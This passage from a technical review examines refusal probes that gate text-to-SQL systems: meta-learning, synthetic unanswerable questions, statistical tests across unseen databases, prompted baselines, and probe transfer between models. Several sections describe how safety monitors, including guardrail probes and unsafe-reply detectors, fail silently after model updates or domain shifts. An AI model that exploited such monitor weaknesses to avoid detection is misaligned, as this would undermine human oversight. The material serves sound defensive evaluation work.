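General-purpose language models that are given the schema in a prompt have since largely replaced such parsers. All 16 systems that Lin and colleagues tested work this way. These models can write SQL for schemas they have never seen, so the parser results are a poor basis for predicting how much a refusal probe would gain from meta-learning.

### Meta-learned probes on hidden states

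No meta-learned refusal probe for text-to-SQL appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest work, *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), presents a hallucination detector that transfers between language models instead of databases. It treats each language model as a domain, and at every training step it holds out one source model and favours updates that also help on that model. The detector compares parts of the hidden states across layers and tokens, because the raw values have different meanings in different models.

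The AUROC scores below are for a detector trained on Qwen and Ministral models and tested on three Llama models.

| Target model | Best method with no trained detector | CHORD without meta-learning | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.830 |

Meta-learning added 0.07 to 0.08 and accounts for most of the detector's lead. The gain is much larger than those on images or in parsing and came from at most five source models, so it would be worth replicating before anyone relies on it. The detector reads the model's answer, so it couldn't block a question before the model writes SQL. By design, its training and test questions come from the same source, whereas in a new text-to-SQL deployment the language model may stay the same while the questions and schema change.

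Meta-learning can find a shared signal only if one exists. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers had little in common when trained on different tasks, and that combinations of several probes didn't generalise reliably. It concludes that the tasks' signals can't be reconciled. By contrast, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a single linear probe for lying did well on every domain when trained on all of them, although some of its other probes transferred very badly, with an AUROC as low as 0.28.

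The two findings can both be true. If one database's best direction is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), the two are at right angles, but (1, 1) may separate the classes in both. However, the all-domain probe was tested only on domains it had seen in training, so its success doesn't show that a new domain would share the direction. The master's thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) reports that training across benchmarks and freezing some parameters eased transfer problems but didn't remove the need for varied training data.

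### Ten labels or three hundred

The alternative to few-shot adaptation is to retrain the probe, which Ren and colleagues do with about 300 labels and ten minutes on one graphics card. Retraining takes so little computing that the case for MAML or prototypical networks depends on how much labelling time they save. At a minute per question, 300 labels take five hours, so a company gating one important database should probably label the questions and retrain.

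Few-shot adaptation would help a software vendor with 200 customers, because labelling 300 questions for each customer would take 1,000 hours, while labelling ten for each would take about 33. It would also help when only an expert with little time can judge the questions, or when the schema changes so often that labels soon go out of date.

Both options take more labelling when unanswerable questions are rare. If one question in twenty is unanswerable, someone has to read about 100 to find five, and about 3,000 to build a balanced set of 300. A developer could use the source probe's scores to find likely cases, but would then miss the unanswerable questions that the probe rates as safe.

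Ten labels are also too few to check the adapted gate. Even if the gate caught all five unanswerable test questions, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%, using a 95% confidence limit. A hospital that needs a trustworthy estimate would have to label more questions for testing, and might then have enough labels to retrain. No published work seems to compare few-shot adaptation with retraining for refusal probes.

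### Making many labelled schemas

MLDG needs many databases with both answerable and unanswerable questions. Ordinary text-to-SQL benchmarks supply answerable questions with correct SQL, and a developer can make these questions unanswerable in several ways.

A developer can delete a column that the correct SQL uses and add control deletions, as in TriageSQL. This produces only missing-column questions.

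A developer can create unanswerable examples without manual labelling by pairing a question with another database's schema. Pairing a question about concert singers with a hospital database gives an "unanswerable" label that is almost certainly correct, but a probe can learn to detect the clash of topics rather than whether the schema has the needed columns. Swapping between two hospital databases gives harder examples but more wrong labels, because the second database may well contain the data needed to answer the question.

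To make ambiguous questions, Dong and colleagues gave a language model the schema, a question, its SQL and one column the question used. The model replaced that column with two similar ones and explained how each fitted the question. Their prompt asked for names that matched the schema's other columns in wording, length and style, which makes the new columns harder to spot by name alone.

**Rewriting questions.** A language model can also add a chosen flaw to a sound question, as in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. A second model and then people checked these questions, and the share that passed varied greatly with the type of flaw.

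| Flaw | Written | Passed by the model | Approved by people | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | 1,108 | 886 | 457 | 41% |
| Unclear intent | 1,108 | 673 | 382 | 34% |
| Conflict with the schema | 1,108 | 933 | 350 | 32% |
| Missing constraint | 2,758 | 692 | 252 | 9% |
| Needs outside knowledge | 2,615 | 1,152 | 200 | 8% |
| Ambiguity | 4,280 | 708 | 200 | 5% |

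These rates don't measure label errors alone, because a reviewer might reject an unanswerable question for sounding unnatural or having the wrong type of flaw. The two totals of exactly 200, the number the benchmark needed, also suggest that reviewers may have stopped once they had enough. Still, people rejected 65% of the questions that the checking model had passed, so a second model is a poor substitute for human review. Questions about missing schema elements skipped this filter, and Lin and colleagues give no comparable rejection figures for them.

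Wrong labels can make the threshold unusable even when they don't change how the probe ranks questions. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 questions meant to be answerable and 1,000 meant to be unanswerable, but 300 of the second group are actually answerable. Then 300 of the 1,300 answerable questions, or 23%, have the wrong label. If the errors are random, a well-trained probe still ranks questions correctly but gives even a clearly answerable one a 23% chance of being unanswerable. Under the hospital competition's scoring, refusing is the better choice when that chance is above about 8%, so a gate using that cut-off would refuse every question.

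Pretend targets held out from the same benchmark are also too easy. Wang and colleagues state that their method assumes the differences among training databases resemble the difference between those databases and the real target. Two databases from one benchmark usually share their question writers and their method of making questions unanswerable. The pretend targets should therefore sometimes come from a different benchmark, contain questions that are unanswerable for different reasons, or have a different share of unanswerable questions.

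### Training a probe from the target schema alone

A developer who can generate labels for many schemas can also generate them for the target schema. A language model writes questions for the new database, and the developer labels them by construction and trains a probe on them using Ren and colleagues' usual method. This approach is data-free, but each database needs its own probe, so it doesn't provide a universal gate. It could take little more than the ten minutes of training, plus the time to generate and check the questions.

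If unanswerable training questions are made by deleting columns from the schema, the complete schema will appear only with answerable questions. The probe could then learn to accept any question that comes with the complete schema, which in live use is every question. Deleting irrelevant columns as a control wouldn't prevent this, because the complete schema would still never be paired with an unanswerable question.

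A better method is to start by adding an imaginary column. If a hospital database records admissions but not discharges, the developer adds a `discharge_date` column and has a model write a question that needs it, such as the average length of stay, together with the SQL. Removing the column restores the real schema and makes the question unanswerable. The resulting examples include the same question with both labels, and the real schema with both answerable and unanswerable questions. Someone still has to confirm that no real column supplies the missing information.

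Invented questions may differ from users' questions even when every label is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that Spider's question writers could see the schema and tended to repeat its words more than users who don't know the schema would. Their parser relied on these repeated words and did much worse without its word-matching features. A language model writing questions from a schema would probably repeat its words too. A probe could then learn to accept questions that contain table or column names and refuse the rest, including a nurse's answerable question about "people who came in" when the table is called `visits`.

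The flaws may also be unrealistic. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their flaws follow a fixed list of types and may not capture the mistakes users naturally make. No one appears to have published results for a refusal probe trained on questions generated from its target schema and tested on real users' questions, so the size of this problem is unknown.

Without labels from users, a team can still run the earlier bag-of-words test on the invented questions, or a filter based on sequences of one to three words, like the one *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* (2024) applied to hospital questions. A team with an unlabelled log can also train a classifier to tell invented questions from logged ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the probe's accuracy on invented questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on users' questions. The team can then have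 a model rewrite the invented questions in the style of the log before retraining the probe.

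## What a gate for any database would need

Ren and colleagues want one probe that can "reliably gate any Text-to-SQL deployment" without re-tuning. A team that trains a probe for one database can test it there, but a universal gate has to work on databases where nobody has tested it, so the evidence for it must come from other databases. No finite test can cover every database, and "reliably" has to be defined numerically before anyone can check it.

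A team could test the narrower claim that, on at least 90% of the databases in a stated population, one gate with one fixed threshold lets through at most 5% of unanswerable questions and refuses at most 5% of answerable ones. The population might be company databases with English-speaking users and prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the limit in Ren and colleagues' main experiments. Each prompt would also have to include the owner's policy, because a gate can't treat identical prompts differently for owners with different policies.

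The ceilings apply to each database because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a gate misses 1% of unanswerable questions on 29 databases and 69% on a thirtieth, the same rate that a downward shift in scores caused in the earlier threshold example. Its average miss rate is 3.3%, well under the ceiling, but the owner of the thirtieth database has very little protection.

How strict each ceiling should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Under the hospital competition's scoring, with a fifth of the questions unanswerable, each percentage point of missed refusals lowers the score by 2.2 points and each percentage point of false refusals lowers it by 0.8. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, the reductions are 0.55 and 0.95 points, so false refusals become the more harmful error. A gate exactly at both 5% ceilings would score 85% in the first case and 92.5%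 in the second, assuming the system writes correct SQL for every answerable question the gate lets through.

### How many questions and how many databases

Suppose the gate catches all 300 unanswerable questions in a test on one database. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of catching all 300 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The miss rate on that database is therefore below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The same formula can bound the share of databases on which the gate fails, provided that the team draws the databases at random from the population and counts each one as a pass or a failure.

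| Number tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

If none of 30 tested databases fails, the failure rate in the population could still be as high as nearly 10%. With one failure among the 30, that upper limit rises to about 15%.

Counting questions instead of databases makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Thirty databases with 300 unanswerable questions each provide 9,000 questions, and if those were independent, a perfect score would put the miss rate below about 0.03%. But the questions for one database share a schema, a group of users and any shift in scores, so errors tend to cluster. The standard adjustment divides the number of questions by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of questions per database and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same database.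 If ρ is 0.1, the 9,000 questions carry about as much information as 291 independent ones. Adding more questions from the same 30 databases would make the estimates for those databases more precise but would add little information about a new database.

To pass, a gate also needs a miss rate clearly below the 5% ceiling. If it is tested on 300 unanswerable questions, it can miss at most eight, because more misses would not rule out a true miss rate of 5%. A gate with a true miss rate of 2% on every database would pass on any one of them 85% of the time, but on all 30 less than 1% of the time. With a true miss rate of 1%, it would pass on all 30 about 90% of the time.

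Testing both ceilings on 30 databases takes 18,000 labelled questions, with 300 answerable and 300 unanswerable for each database. Existing tests are far smaller. Ren and colleagues held out 300 questions from MD-Enterprise, which covers six domains. If these were split evenly by domain and label, each domain had 25 unanswerable questions, and catching all 25 would still leave a true miss rate of 11% plausible.

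### A test on unseen schemas

The team should hold out whole schemas, along with any near copies. Two hospitals that bought the same records software may have almost identical tables, so both should go in the training set or both in the test set. The test questions should also come from different writers than the training questions and be built by a different method, because a probe can learn either as a shortcut. Public benchmarks aren't a random sample of databases. AMBROSIA's 846 databases all come from one method, so they offer much less variety than databases from 846 separate companies would.

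Each database's test should cover every ground on which its users' questions might be unanswerable. Dividing 300 questions among the 13 grounds listed at the start gives about 23 for each, and even if the gate caught all 23, its true miss rate for that ground could plausibly be as high as 12%. Results for each ground therefore have to be pooled across many databases, and a ground that appears in only a few of them will still be poorly tested.

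Before anyone sees the test labels, the team should fix the language model version, prompt, layer, probe weights and threshold. Small choices can change the result, as the choice of layer did in Kamiński and colleagues' transfer tests.

The labels need checking too, because a question that comes with reference SQL isn't always answerable in the sense used here. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, examined BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. The answer to one in ten of its development questions depends on a choice about the calculation, such as whether to count distinct people or rows. For 79 questions, about 5% of the set, both interpretations were valid. A gate that correctly refused those 79 as ambiguous would appear to have a 5% false-refusal rate, which would use up the whole allowance.

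The results should include the average, the worst database's result and the number of databases that failed. Some variation between databases is due to chance. If a gate's true miss rate were 2% on all 30 databases, the worst would typically show 11 misses in 300 unanswerable questions, or 3.7%.

### The prompted rival

A universal gate also has to beat a prompted model, which needs no labelled questions either. Lin and colleagues made the broadest comparison in 2026, testing 16 models. Some combinations of model and prompt did much better than the averages given earlier for the mild warning and for the prompt that asserts a flaw. The abstention score in the table is roughly the percentage of flawed questions for which the model withheld SQL.

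| Model | Prompt | Abstention score, flawed questions | Sound questions given SQL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May contain errors | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | May contain errors | 69.2 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | May contain errors | 50.9 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | May contain errors | 90.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Is flawed | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Is flawed | 93.8 | 97.4 |
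| GPT-6.1-Sol | Is flawed | 96.5 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Is flawed | 72.6 | 78.8 |

LLaMA 4 Maverick comes close to both 5% ceilings, with about 6% missed refusals and 3% false refusals. Under the hospital scoring, these rates would give a score of 84%, again assuming correct SQL. The model labelled only 36% of the sound questions as valid but wrote SQL for nearly all of them. A developer would have to ignore the label and count a question as accepted if the model wrote SQL for it. This gate would act only after the model has written a query, but before the database runs it.

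These figures probably overstate how well prompting works. The two best rows are the most balanced of 48 combinations, and a developer without labels wouldn't know to choose them. The sound questions come from public benchmarks that the models may have seen in training, which could make the altered versions easier to spot. Lin and colleagues also pool all the databases, so a model could do badly on some of them without the table showing it.

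Missing columns remain difficult for prompted models. With the mild warning, models detected 92% of the flaws when Lin and colleagues rewrote the question to conflict with the schema, but only 59% when the schema lacked a required table, column or link. The second case resembles the hospital database without discharge dates. In 73% of the 8,000 failures that Lin and colleagues classified, the model had filled the gap with an assumption.

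Xu and colleagues tested whether current models report a different kind of assumption, a choice about how to calculate a figure. For example, if one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, the "average rental price per day" is $2.00 when the system averages the films' daily prices, but $1.50 when it divides the average price by the average duration. They prompted four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, to state any assumption that the question left open and to give SQL for other interpretations. Across 204 such questions, the models mentioned the choice 38% to 70% of the time. They gave both answers in only 15% to 58% of the cases where they could compute both.

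When a model left out an interpretation, it still wrote the correct SQL 72% to 94% of the time if given a question that specified that interpretation. Xu and colleagues therefore built a system that first decides whether a question is ambiguous and then answers each interpretation in a separate call. The share of ambiguous questions for which it gave every interpretation was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than for a system that returns a single answer, with no loss of precision on clear questions. Answering each interpretation is more useful than refusing an ambiguous question, but it needs a gate that separates ambiguity from missing data.

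Prompted models seem to do even worse when the problem lies in the data. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed or contradicted information in spreadsheets and CSV files to make questions unanswerable. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, scored 24%, with half credit for responses that noted the problem but still included a guess. The models rarely detected conflicting values, and a refusal probe that receives only the schema couldn't detect them at all.

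### Recognising an unfamiliar database

A probe scores any prompt, however different it is from the training data. A gate could therefore use a separate check to decide whether a new database falls within the range of databases the gate was tested on. This check requires no labels because it uses only the model's hidden states. On the first day it can use hidden states from the schema, and later it can add those from users' questions.

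Distance-based detection measures how far a new question's hidden state is from those of the source questions. Plain distance can mislead because some features vary much more than others. If source questions typically vary by 10 units on one feature and by 1 unit on another, a gap of 5 units is unremarkable on the first but very unusual on the second. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring gaps relative to the usual spread, and it also adjusts for features that vary together.

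Density-based detection instead fits a probability distribution to the source hidden states and flags prompts whose hidden states fall where the source data are sparse or absent. This helps when the source data form separate clusters. If hospital databases cluster around −10 on some feature and shop databases around +10, a new database at 0 is exactly at the average but resembles neither group. Measuring the distance to the nearest source example would also catch this case.

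A developer can set the cutoff by treating each source database in turn as new and measuring its distance from the others. With 30 source databases, setting the cutoff at the largest of these distances would wrongly flag a similar new database about once in 31 times. The developer should hold out whole databases rather than single questions, because two questions about the same schema will nearly always be close together.

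When a database falls outside the range, the gate shouldn't apply its usual threshold. Refusing every question would be safe but useless, so the system could pass questions to a prompted model, warn users that the gate is untested there, or require a person to approve each query until the team has collected enough labels to train a local probe. For high-stakes uses, it may be best not to open the system to users until then.

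The test has to count these exclusions, because a gate that excluded every database as out of range would never break either ceiling. If a gate excluded 10 of the 30 test databases and passed the test on the other 20, it could still fail on up to 14% of the databases it accepts, and a third of the sample would have no working gate.

The gate can make a wrong decision even when the distance is small. Adding `discharge_date` to a hospital schema changes perhaps a few tokens in a thousand, so the distance is small, but the question about length of stay becomes answerable. Two hospitals with identical schemas but different unstated policies have a distance of zero and still need different decisions. The gate may also work when the distance is large, since a probe may compare questions with schemas well on an unfamiliar topic.

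Domain-invariant training makes this check harder. If it has made TRGE's features similar across all databases, the developer can't use distances between those features to identify an unusual database. The developer would have to measure distance in the language model's original hidden states, where databases differ in many ways that don't affect the probe.

The evidence that distance predicts failure is limited. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred safety probes between two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Transfer to Toxic-chat was worse, and its examples were also farther from the source examples. They compared only these two directions and left predicting transfer failures to future work.

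### Moving a probe to another language model

A universal gate may also have to work when the language model changes. Two models can arrange the same information in completely different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though both models have the same number of layers and hidden states of the same length.

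Their solution describes each prompt by its relation to a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors. Both models process the same anchors, and the probe receives the angle between the new prompt and each anchor:

```
r_i(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) )
```

Here *g*(*x*) joins the hidden states from all layers at one position in prompt *x*, and *a_i* is the *i*th anchor. Suppose a prompt is at (1, 0) and an anchor is at (1, 1) in one model, 45° apart. If a second model has the same hidden states rotated by 90°, the points are at (0, 1) and (−1, 1), still 45° apart. A probe trained on such angles can therefore run on the second model, which needs only one unlabelled pass over the anchors.

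Bakker and Louizos used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for trivia and safety, and four with 4 to 12 billion for maths. They treated each model in turn as the target and chose the source probe that did best on the other labelled models. The probes used 300 anchors, or 600 for safety. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and its last row is a test on GPT-OSS-20B, which was not in the original group.

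| Task | Anchored or standard probe trained on the target model | Transferred anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two choices) | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 89.1 | 73.1 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 |
| Correct maths solution | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Correct maths solution, GPT-OSS-20B | 78.5–78.7 | 52.4–53.1 |

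Across the three kinds of task, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the AUROC above chance. On maths, for example, AUROC fell from 81.8 to 78.0, which is a drop from 31.8 to 28 points above chance, so the probe kept 88%. But the GPT-OSS result shows that transfer can fail almost completely even when the target model's hidden states contain a usable signal. Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from a single model, Llama-3.2-3B.

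The most relevant tests for a universal gate change both the model and the dataset at once. In those tests, AUROC averaged 86.1 on trivia, but it was 70.5 from one maths dataset to another and 65.1 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat. No one seems to have tried the method on database schemas, where the angles might mostly reflect which database the prompt contains and change very little when one column is missing.

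### When the same model gets an update

Replacing a model with its next version is a smaller change, but it can still change the right threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds. They tested 16 updates between public models, two of them on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons.

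The largest failure was from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. An update from one Mistral chat model to the next instead cut the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. For a text-to-SQL gate, such a drop in the catch rate would be more dangerous than a rise in false alarms, as in the earlier threshold example.

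False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model. In the second group, where most updates were between chat models, false alarms at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to routine maintenance, but the groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

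Shire and Kim could restore the false-alarm rate without collecting new labels. In the first group, they scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold to flag 1% of them again. The rate on other prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The developer of a universal gate could do the same with stored answerable questions from the source databases. That would correct a shift caused by the new model, but a database with its own shift would still need a different threshold.

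Measures of how much the model had changed did not reliably show whether the gate still worked. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity between hidden states was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-alarm rate more than tripled. Across the layers tested in the first group, a check for any change in the distribution of scores caught 97% of the damaging changes but also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. Estimating the false-alarm rate from the stored prompts caught 92% of the damaging changes and cleared 90% of the harmless ones.

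An unchanged model can produce slightly different hidden states because graphics cards round numbers differently depending on the precision and on how many prompts they process at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect with 768 probes on three models, using three batch sizes and three precisions. When probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of their decisions changed between runs. When they read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 12.9% changed in cases where rounding had led the model to write different text.

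A refusal probe reads the prompt, so ordinary rounding should rarely affect it. But Khatri's tasks were sentiment and spam, and questions close to a strict threshold could be more sensitive. In 16-bit floating point (float16), Gemma-3-4B produced invalid numbers in every hidden state recorded from the middle layer onwards. Ren and colleagues' probe replaces such numbers with zeros, so with this model it would receive the same input and return the same score for every prompt of a given length. The gate should instead stop with an error when it finds invalid numbers.

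### Closed models

Ren and colleagues' probe requires access to the language model's hidden states, which commercial APIs generally don't provide. They argue that this requirement suits financial companies that run models on their own machines for privacy. But a gate that relies on a hidden-state probe can't cover deployments that use closed models. Relative representations don't remove this limit, because they also require the target model's hidden states.

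A developer using a closed model could still use a probe by placing a small open model in front of the closed one. The open model would process the schema and question, the probe would read its hidden states, and the gate would pass only accepted questions to the closed model. This is possible because answerability depends on the question, schema and policy, not on which model writes the SQL. The setup adds a full pass through another model, and the gate can't detect when the closed model will make a mistake on an answerable question.

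The same arrangement removes most of the problems with model updates. The developer can keep the open model, its numerical precision and its software fixed for years while upgrading the SQL writer as often as they like. If newer models get better at spotting flaws, the gate won't benefit, so the developer should keep comparing it with the latest model prompted to do the same job.

### One universal probe or many local ones

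A universal probe needs many labels before its first use. If a vendor trains it on 300 labelled questions from each of 100 databases and tests it on 600 from each of another 30, it needs 48,000 labels, or 800 hours of labelling at one minute each. A probe built for a single database needs 900 labels, 300 for training and 600 for the same test.

| | One universal probe | A separate probe for each database |
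|---|---|---|
| Labels before the first deployment | 48,000 | None |
| Labels for each new database | None, or 600 with a local test | 900 |
| After a schema change | Check that the database is still in range | Correct the affected labels and retrain |
| After a change of gate model | Retrain and repeat the 30-database test | Retrain and retest with the stored labels |
| What an auditor can verify | The failure rate across a population | The error rates on the owner's database |

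On these figures, the universal probe needs fewer labels than separate probes once a vendor has more than about 53 databases. With 200 customers, it needs 48,000 labels and separate probes need 180,000. If every customer wants a local test before trusting the universal probe, its total rises to 168,000, which removes most of the saving. A local test of 59 answerable and 59 unanswerable questions would need far fewer labels, but the gate would have to make no errors. A gate with a true miss rate of 1% would fail on the unanswerable questions alone 45% of the time.

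Local probes are easier to maintain than they first appear. Changing the gate model means retraining them, but the stored labels remain valid because the change doesn't affect whether a question is answerable. At ten minutes each, retraining 200 probes would take about 33 hours on one graphics card. Schema changes are harder to handle because someone has to find the questions whose labels have changed, whereas a universal probe would only need the new schema.

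A universal probe is a single system, so its developers can examine it closely with minimal pairs and the other controls for shortcuts, but a fault in it affects every customer at once. A more serious problem for a hospital is that the 30-database test doesn't measure the gate's error rate on the hospital's own database. Even if the gate passes on all 30 databases, it could fail for nearly 20 of the vendor's 200 customers, and without local labels neither the vendor nor the customers would know which ones.
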